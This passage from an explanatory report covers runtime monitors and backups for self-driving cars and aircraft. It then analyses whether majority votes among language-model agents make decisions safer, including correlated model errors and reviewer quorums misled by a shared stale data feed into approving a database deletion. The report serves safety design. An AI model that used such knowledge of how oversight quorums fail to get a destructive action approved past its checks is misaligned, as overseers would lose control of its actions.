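That assumes a steady speed and a monitor that checks continuously. Suppose instead that the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the network might be accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared. By the time the brakes act, the car could be travelling at 21.2 metres per second and have covered 8.2 metres. It would then need another 28.1 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at any check that finds the obstacle within about 36 metres.

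The proof holds only if its assumptions about the road are correct. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the distance needed to stop rises to 64 metres. If the monitor still used 36 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at 15 metres per second.

An aircraft's recoverable states depend on height, speed, attitude and more, so they are harder to find. Engineers can work out in advance a formula for when to switch to the backup, which is quick to check in flight. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such formulas can be too cautious. Engineers can instead have the system calculate where it could go next during operation, but this takes computing time. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) proposes several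 backups that run at different rates, so the system can choose among them when computing power is limited.

### How much safer the system becomes

The system can fail dangerously if the monitor misses an unsafe command or if the backup fails when the monitor calls on it. This gives an upper limit:

dangerous rate ≤ u × m + r × b.

Here u is the rate of unsafe commands, m is the chance that the monitor misses one, r is the rate of calls on the backup (including false alarms), and b is the chance that the backup fails on a call. The true rate may be lower because the network may correct a bad command before it does harm.

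Suppose a car's network gives an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these commands. The monitor also raises a false alarm once in 100 hours. The backup responds to each alarm by stopping the car, and one stop in 10,000 ends in a serious crash, the figure assumed earlier for stopping in a live lane. Missed commands then contribute 10⁻⁶ dangerous events per hour, and backup stops contribute 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one dangerous event in about 480,000 hours, compared with one in 1,000 hours without the monitor.

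False alarms cause almost half of the remaining danger. A stricter monitor misses fewer unsafe commands but raises more false alarms, as these invented settings show:

| Monitor setting | Unsafe commands missed | False alarms | Dangerous events per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 10.2 |
| Medium | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 hours | 2.1 |
| Strict | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 hours | 10.2 |

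The strict monitor is no safer than the lenient one, and it stops the car about 50 times as often. If each stop takes the car out of service for half an hour, the strict monitor causes about three minutes of downtime per hour of driving.

Testing these figures is easier than testing the whole car for 480,000 hours at a time. But to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than one unsafe command in 1,000, testers need it to catch 3,000 in a row. The network would take 3 million hours to produce that many, so testers have to create them artificially, and the artificial ones may be easier to catch than real ones. A proof can supplement the tests of the backup, as it can for the simple channel that may be perfect.

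### Checking what the network has seen

A monitor can't calculate a stopping distance to an obstacle that hasn't been detected. If it gets its list of obstacles from the network, it will miss whatever the network misses. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the monitor a separate obstacle detector that contains no neural network.

The detector uses lidar measurements. In each direction, it starts with the nearest point on the ground and follows the points outwards and upwards. It marks an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees. It doesn't classify the obstacle, so changing classifications can't cause errors as they did in Uber's software in Tempe.

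From the angles of the laser beams, the researchers derived a rule for what the detector is certain to find. An obstacle at distance x is detectable if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be. If the car must have a distance D in which to stop, its highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where L is the computing delay. For obstacles at least 0.75 metres high, the height they assumed for the back of a saloon car, the limit was 17.7 metres per second (64 km/h). That corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100 metres.

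The calculation assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds. In the researchers' timing tests, the longest times for detecting obstacles and checking them against the network's list add up to 0.048 seconds. That delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 metres per second.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather recordings published by Waymo. The recordings contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, and an automatic comparison found that the detector had met the requirements for 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that none was a real miss. In 153 cases the label was inaccurate, and in ten the detector had split a vehicle into pieces. Many labels show the same vehicle in successive images, so the test included fewer than 7,565 independent cases. The proof covers how the detector separates obstacles from the ground,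 but not how it then groups points and filters out noise.

They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, and in some they deleted the vehicle from the network's output. Below the speed limit, the backup avoided a collision whenever braking from the start would have avoided one. Above it, the backup had more collisions than braking from the start, as the theory predicted.

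### Letting the network help the monitor

Perception Simplex may brake unnecessarily for an obstacle beside the car's path because its monitor has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) lets the network and the safety software exchange information.

When the safety software finds an obstacle that the network missed, it can send the obstacle's position to the network and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the backup applies the brakes. The safety software also receives the network's estimate of the lanes. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

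Safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue for an exception when neither the lane estimate nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. They reason that the car already needs correct lane estimates to drive safely, just as it needs working brakes. Under that condition, a missed obstacle alone still can't cause a collision. They rule out using any processing step that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one fault there could make both detectors miss the same obstacle.

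The exception adds risk when the lane estimate and the obstacle detector fail together. Suppose a lane error alone leads to a crash in 10 per cent of cases, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so in 90 per cent, and a lane error misleads the safety software half the time. If both fail, the chance of a crash is 91 per cent with the network alone, 10 per cent with Perception Simplex and about 50 per cent with the new design. The added risk is large in this example, though the paper calls it marginal. In the tests, a single network produced both outputs from the same sensor data, so an unusual scene might make both wrong.

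The main tests were 60 simulated drives, ten for each design in each situation. The researchers made the network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying commands it had given on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

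Lane information made the car much more useful without causing a collision, but ten drives are too few to show that the crash rate is low. The network in these tests couldn't accept a request for a new plan, so the researchers tested replanning in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 drives past an obstacle in its lane. They have not yet tested lane information and replanning requests together in one system. In all the tests, they assumed that the sensors worked and obstacles were stationary, and the main tests took place in clear daylight without other traffic.

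### Aviation's rules

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM wrote mainly for drones and still lists in its 2026 volume of standards. The 2017 first edition grew out of NASA research on small unmanned aircraft.

The standard separates the threshold at which the backup takes over from the outer limit that the aircraft must never cross. The gap between them must allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. Designers may rely on the system only in conditions where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. If the monitor works by day and at dusk but the backup can't handle strong wind, the system is approved only for daytime and dusk without strong wind.

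ASTM sets no failure rate of its own. The aircraft's safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the backup. ASTM also recommends an acceptable false-alarm rate and measures to prevent rapid switching back and forth. In the car example, the monitor might wait until the obstacle is 50 metres away, rather than 37, before returning control. Runtime assurance can replace some of the usual evidence about the main controller, but ASTM warns designers not to use it to make up for poor design.

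Monitoring has a more supplementary role in EASA's guidance on machine learning. The agency's concept paper calls for evidence of how developers trained and tested the network. Where that evidence leaves too much risk, the chapter on risk mitigation adds a further layer of protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. The paper's second issue covers AI that assists people or works under their oversight. A proposed third issue, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present.

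These concept papers are guidance, and binding rules are still at an early stage. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on general specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

In a 2026 paper for the UN's aviation agency, EASA wrote that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. A good monitor could reduce that reliance, which might reduce the evidence a developer needs about the network. The developer would then need stronger evidence about the monitor.

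### When both use the same sensors

Perception Simplex protects against mistakes in interpreting lidar data, but the network and the monitor both depend on the lidar. If a tenth of the network's unsafe commands occur in heavy spray, and the monitor misses one in ten of those, the monitor's overall miss rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.1 per cent. The dangerous rate in the earlier example then becomes almost six times as high.

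The designers propose lowering the speed limit as the lidar's range shrinks. By their rule of thumb, haze cuts the range from 100 metres to 10, which would reduce the safe speed to about 12 metres per second. Dense fog cuts the range to 1 metre, so the detector can't work, because the nearest patch of ground it measures is 3.9 metres away. The car also has to recognise the haze, which the designers leave to other methods.

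They plan to add verified detectors for other types of sensor. The aviation standard likewise allows several monitors that use different methods and inputs, and it requires checks on incoming data. These checks can catch a frozen or impossible reading, but they may miss a plausible reading that leaves out a pedestrian.

### When no simple action is safe

The F-16 could recover by pulling up, but some systems have no such manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues accept that runtime assurance is sometimes inappropriate. The proof for Synergistic Simplex assumes the car starts in a state with a safe action available, and this action always leads to another such state. Other drivers can make this assumption false. If a car travelling at the same 20 metres per second pulls in 5 metres ahead and brakes equally hard, the 0.3-second delay uses up 6 metres, so braking cannot prevent a collision.

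A designer can restrict where the vehicle operates, for example to roads with little merging traffic. The aviation standard also allows several backups, with a rule for choosing the one with the least risk. A car might pull over when it can and brake in its lane only when it can't, which would avoid some of the harm that stopped cars cause. But to pull over, the backup must detect lanes, kerbs and cyclists. Each added ability makes the backup more useful but also harder to verify and more like the controller it is meant to protect against.

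### When the rule leaves out the danger

A rule about obstacles 0.75 metres high does not guarantee that a car travelling at the speed limit will avoid a person lying in the road. Because floodwater is flat, the rule probably would not have stopped the Waymo car that drove into a flood in April 2026 either.

Braking can also be the wrong response to a danger that the rule describes. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the network misses the deer, the backup brakes. Once the network detects it, the backup stops intervening, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse crash with another vehicle. The backup can't compare the two outcomes, so that decision is left to the unverified network.

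The designers reply that they never claimed to cover every danger. They focused on missed obstacles because investigators' reports on four fatal crashes described software that failed to detect, or disregarded, something in the vehicle's path. Engineers can add more verified checks one at a time, while the network still handles everything else. Hobbs and colleagues similarly present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in a system whose main controller is already somewhat trustworthy.

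That is a sound defence of a limited claim, but the dangers left out can account for most of the total risk. If a fifth of the network's unsafe commands involve dangers that no rule describes, the monitor misses at least that fifth. The dangerous rate in the earlier example then rises from 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which makes the car five times safer than without a monitor, instead of nearly 500 times. A better obstacle detector or a more reliable backup would hardly change the rate, so the developer would have to add rules for the missing dangers or improve the network.

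## Do several language-model agents checking one decision make it safer?

A runtime monitor needs a rule it can check, and many decisions have no such rule. Suppose a language-model agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and use other software, proposes deleting a copy of a company's database because nobody seems to be using it. A developer who doesn't trust one agent's judgement can have several agents review the proposal and allow the deletion only if a majority approves. This is majority voting with language models in place of computers, and it works only if the voters rarely get the same decision wrong.

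### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked very well on one long, repetitive task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

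A model that is right 99 per cent of the time would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million moves. Meyerson and colleagues therefore treated each move as a separate task. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. They repeated the request until the model had given one answer k more times than any other.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. The probability of choosing the wrong answer is therefore

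1 ÷ [1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ].

For p = 0.99, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong choice at one step | Expected wrong choices in the whole puzzle | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 4.1 |

Raising the lead from three to four cuts expected errors about a hundredfold and needs only a third more computing. In the experiment, a lead of three was enough because the model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000, and the run finished without a mistake.

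The formula assumes that errors are independent from one sample to the next and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. In the full run, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested only whether the model could follow it.

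### When the wrong answer is the likeliest

A model can average a 99 per cent success rate across all steps and still be wrong most of the time at one of them. At that step, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time there, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong answer 77 per cent of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises that to 98 per cent.

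Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The board is a single row of cells, with equal numbers of red and blue checkers at opposite ends and one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two colours. OpenAI's o4-mini, voting with a lead of three, solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of runs with 11 checkers of each colour but in only 16 per cent with 12. The larger puzzle takes only 168 moves, compared with the million in Towers of Hanoi, but the model got a few of those 168 wrong more than half the time, typically because it left one checker out of a long row of identical ones when it wrote down the new position.

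To address this, Pushkin and Abbé changed the question as well as repeating it. When the model's answers to a step disagreed, they asked it to write out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and from the one before, and took a vote on what these longer answers implied for the disputed step. This raised the success rate with 12 checkers from 16 to 56 per cent, but used more than four times as much computation as simple voting. The hard steps differed considerably from model to model, so a second model might have outvoted the first at some of them, although they did not test that.

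### Models that share their mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so using models from different companies may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, 349 models agreed on 42 per cent of their joint errors, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

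Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Still, if several models choose the same tempting option, it can win a vote. Models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A developer who picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than expected.

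These figures show which wrong answers the models choose but don't measure how often a vote fails. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) measured that directly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, giving 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law with no access to outside sources. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. On questions that some models got wrong, those models picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

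The vote included some weak models, the worst of which scored 58 per cent, but they don't explain the result. If 15 models with these scores had made independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Voting still beat the average model, which scored 75 per cent, so it is useful to a developer who doesn't know which model is best.

The same pattern appears in forecasting, though the measurement is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. But if two forecasters answered 50 per cent to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, because both would be too low whenever the event happened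 and too high whenever it didn't. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were rather than a shared misconception.

### The effective number of voters

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlation weakens a group. Suppose there are N voters, each voter's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

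σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N.

For independent voters, it would be σ² divided by their number. The group's average is therefore as steady as that of

N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent voters. As N grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it, so ρ sets a ceiling much as the beta factor does for hardware channels.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ for small models answering questions about common misconceptions. For copies of the same model it averaged 0.68. Ten such voters count as

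10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 ÷ 7.12 ≈ 1.4

independent ones, and a thousand would count as 1.5. Between different models, ρ was 0.40, so ten would count as about 2.2. In a simulated betting market, groups of between five and 40 copies were right 66 to 70 per cent of the time. A single copy working alone scored 70 per cent.

Larger and newer models have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compares the judgments of nine models from seven companies with the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, chose the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

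| Group | Voters | Effective number | Average single model right | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 1.4 | 70.2% | 67.6% |
| Models from seven companies (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |

The three leading models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Adding many more voters hardly helps, since Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models counted as only about two.

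Kohli's result for unanimous verdicts may be the most worrying for safety. A person is likely to trust a decision that all nine models approve, but 9 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the models' errors had been independent. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the "right" answer was partly a matter of opinion. However, even on the sentences where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

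The effective number describes the spread of the average error and does not by itself predict how often a majority will be wrong. Consider two large groups of models in which each model errs on 10 per cent of questions and ρ is one third:

- In one group, a quarter of the questions are difficult, and each model gets 40 per cent of those wrong and none of the others. Most models are right on every question, so the majority's error rate falls towards zero as the group grows.
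- In the other group, one question in 13 is misleading, and each model gets 70 per cent of those wrong and 5 per cent of the others. The majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions, so its error rate approaches 7.7 per cent.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. To predict how much a vote will help, a developer therefore has to find those situations, and can't identify them from an average correlation.

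The correlation must also be measured between the models' errors, not their votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculated that five models counted as only 1.6 independent models because their votes varied together more than chance would predict. By that method, five perfect models would count as one, because they would always vote the same way.

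### When the reviewers share their evidence

Even models that reason differently can all be misled by the same false information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, give the example of a proposal to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service reports that the copy is handling no queries when the copy is handling three. Every reviewer that relies on the service has good reason to approve the deletion. Byzantine agreement wouldn't prevent this, because each reviewer follows the rules and reports its vote honestly.

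He and Yu propose counting how many separate faults it would take to mislead a deciding majority of reviewers. A developer lists the possible faults, such as a stale data feed, a corrupted document or a mistake by one reviewer, and the reviewers each fault could affect. The measure is the smallest number of faults that could together affect enough reviewers to approve the action.

Suppose three of five reviewers must approve, and three of them rely on one stale feed. That feed alone can produce the three approvals needed, so the measure is one, although there are five votes. Adding two reviewers with their own sources doesn't help if three approvals are still enough, because three reviewers still rely on the feed. Moving one of those three to a separate source raises the measure to two. Requiring four approvals out of five does too, but it also blocks more safe actions. If each reviewer independently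 rejects one safe action in 20 by mistake, the share blocked rises from about 0.1 to 2.3 per cent.

He and Yu prove that a group of any size can have a measure of one. They also prove that adding reviewers never raises the measure if the required number of approvals stays the same, and that discovering a shared source never raises it either. If the measure is two, they prove that no single fault on the list can cause an unsafe approval. This holds only if every mistaken approval comes from a listed fault, the records show every reviewer that each fault could reach, and approving an unsafe action always counts as a mistake.

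The theorems contain no failure rates, so He and Yu also ran simulations. When a fault reached all three reviewers and two approvals were enough, the group approved 97 per cent of the unsafe actions. When each reviewer had separate evidence and the fault reached only one, the group approved 6.7 per cent. Giving the reviewers different model names but the same evidence made almost no difference.

These figures follow from the simulation's settings and don't measure how language models behave. The simulated reviewers were random draws with a fixed chance of being misled. If that chance is 0.94, the formula for triple modular redundancy gives a probability of 3(0.94)² − 2(0.94)³, or 99 per cent, that at least two of three reviewers wrongly approve. Seven reviewers with a four-vote majority would be wrong 99.96 per cent of the time, so adding reviewers who share the same bad evidence makes the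 mistake slightly more likely. A real model might notice that the feed is out of date and refuse to approve. He and Yu have prepared 120 test tasks that could measure this but have not yet run them on real models.

The measure also depends on how far back the developer traces each source. Two reviewers may use separate programs that both read the same database. If the developer lists only faults in the programs, it takes two faults to mislead both reviewers, but if she also lists faults in the database, it takes one. Similarly, three copies of one model with separate evidence have a measure of two in the simulation only because He and Yu left faults in the model itself off the list. Developers would need detailed records of each reviewer's sources, and a gap in those records would make the group look safer than it is.

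### Which changes help most

The strongest evidence supports adding exact checks wherever the task allows them. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only around 90 per cent of the time. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them also reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. In Checkers Jumping, a program could also count the cells in each answer. A row with a missing checker is one cell too short, so the program would reject that answer even if it received every vote.

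An exact check also means that only one model needs to be right. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the Colombian law questions, so a perfect check could have raised the score from 84.3 per cent to that level. No such check exists for most legal questions.

A check can give the wrong answer if its data is wrong. For example, a rule that allows deletion when there are no active queries will approve the deletion if it reads the stale feed. Separate sources of evidence are therefore the next priority, or the first when no exact check is available. The argument for them is mostly logical, because voting cannot restore information that none of the voters has. Two of Manrique and colleagues' ten hardest questions depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and a third depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their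 training data. No one has yet measured how much separate evidence would reduce real agents' errors.

Using different models comes third, because experiments have found only a small benefit. Begin and colleagues gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, which reduced the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, but accuracy did not clearly change. Mixing two models lowered the correlation to 0.40. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a group of six leading ones, which doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 but raised the vote's accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The three leading models in the table did better by themselves.

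Choosing models by measuring their shared errors works a little better than choosing them from different companies. In Kohli's test, models from the same company had an error correlation of 0.44, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for models from different companies. Li and colleagues looked for strong models that duplicated one another's errors and replaced at most two of them with models that ranked lower individually. The accuracy of the majority vote rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding the right replacements required questions with known answers, which a developer could also use to look for situations in which most models are wrong.

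It is unclear whether developers could train models to share fewer errors. Begin and colleagues blame preference training, in which a model learns from examples of answers that people or other models preferred. In one family of models, it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues applied a different form of preference training to three models and found that the correlation between them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two results need not conflict, because such training may well make copies of one model more alike without having that effect on different models.

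For the proposed deletion, the developer could start with a program that queries the database directly for active connections. If it finds any, it blocks the deletion, however many agents approve it. If it finds none, she can give the reviewers separate records, such as network traffic and recent transactions, before paying for a second company's model.
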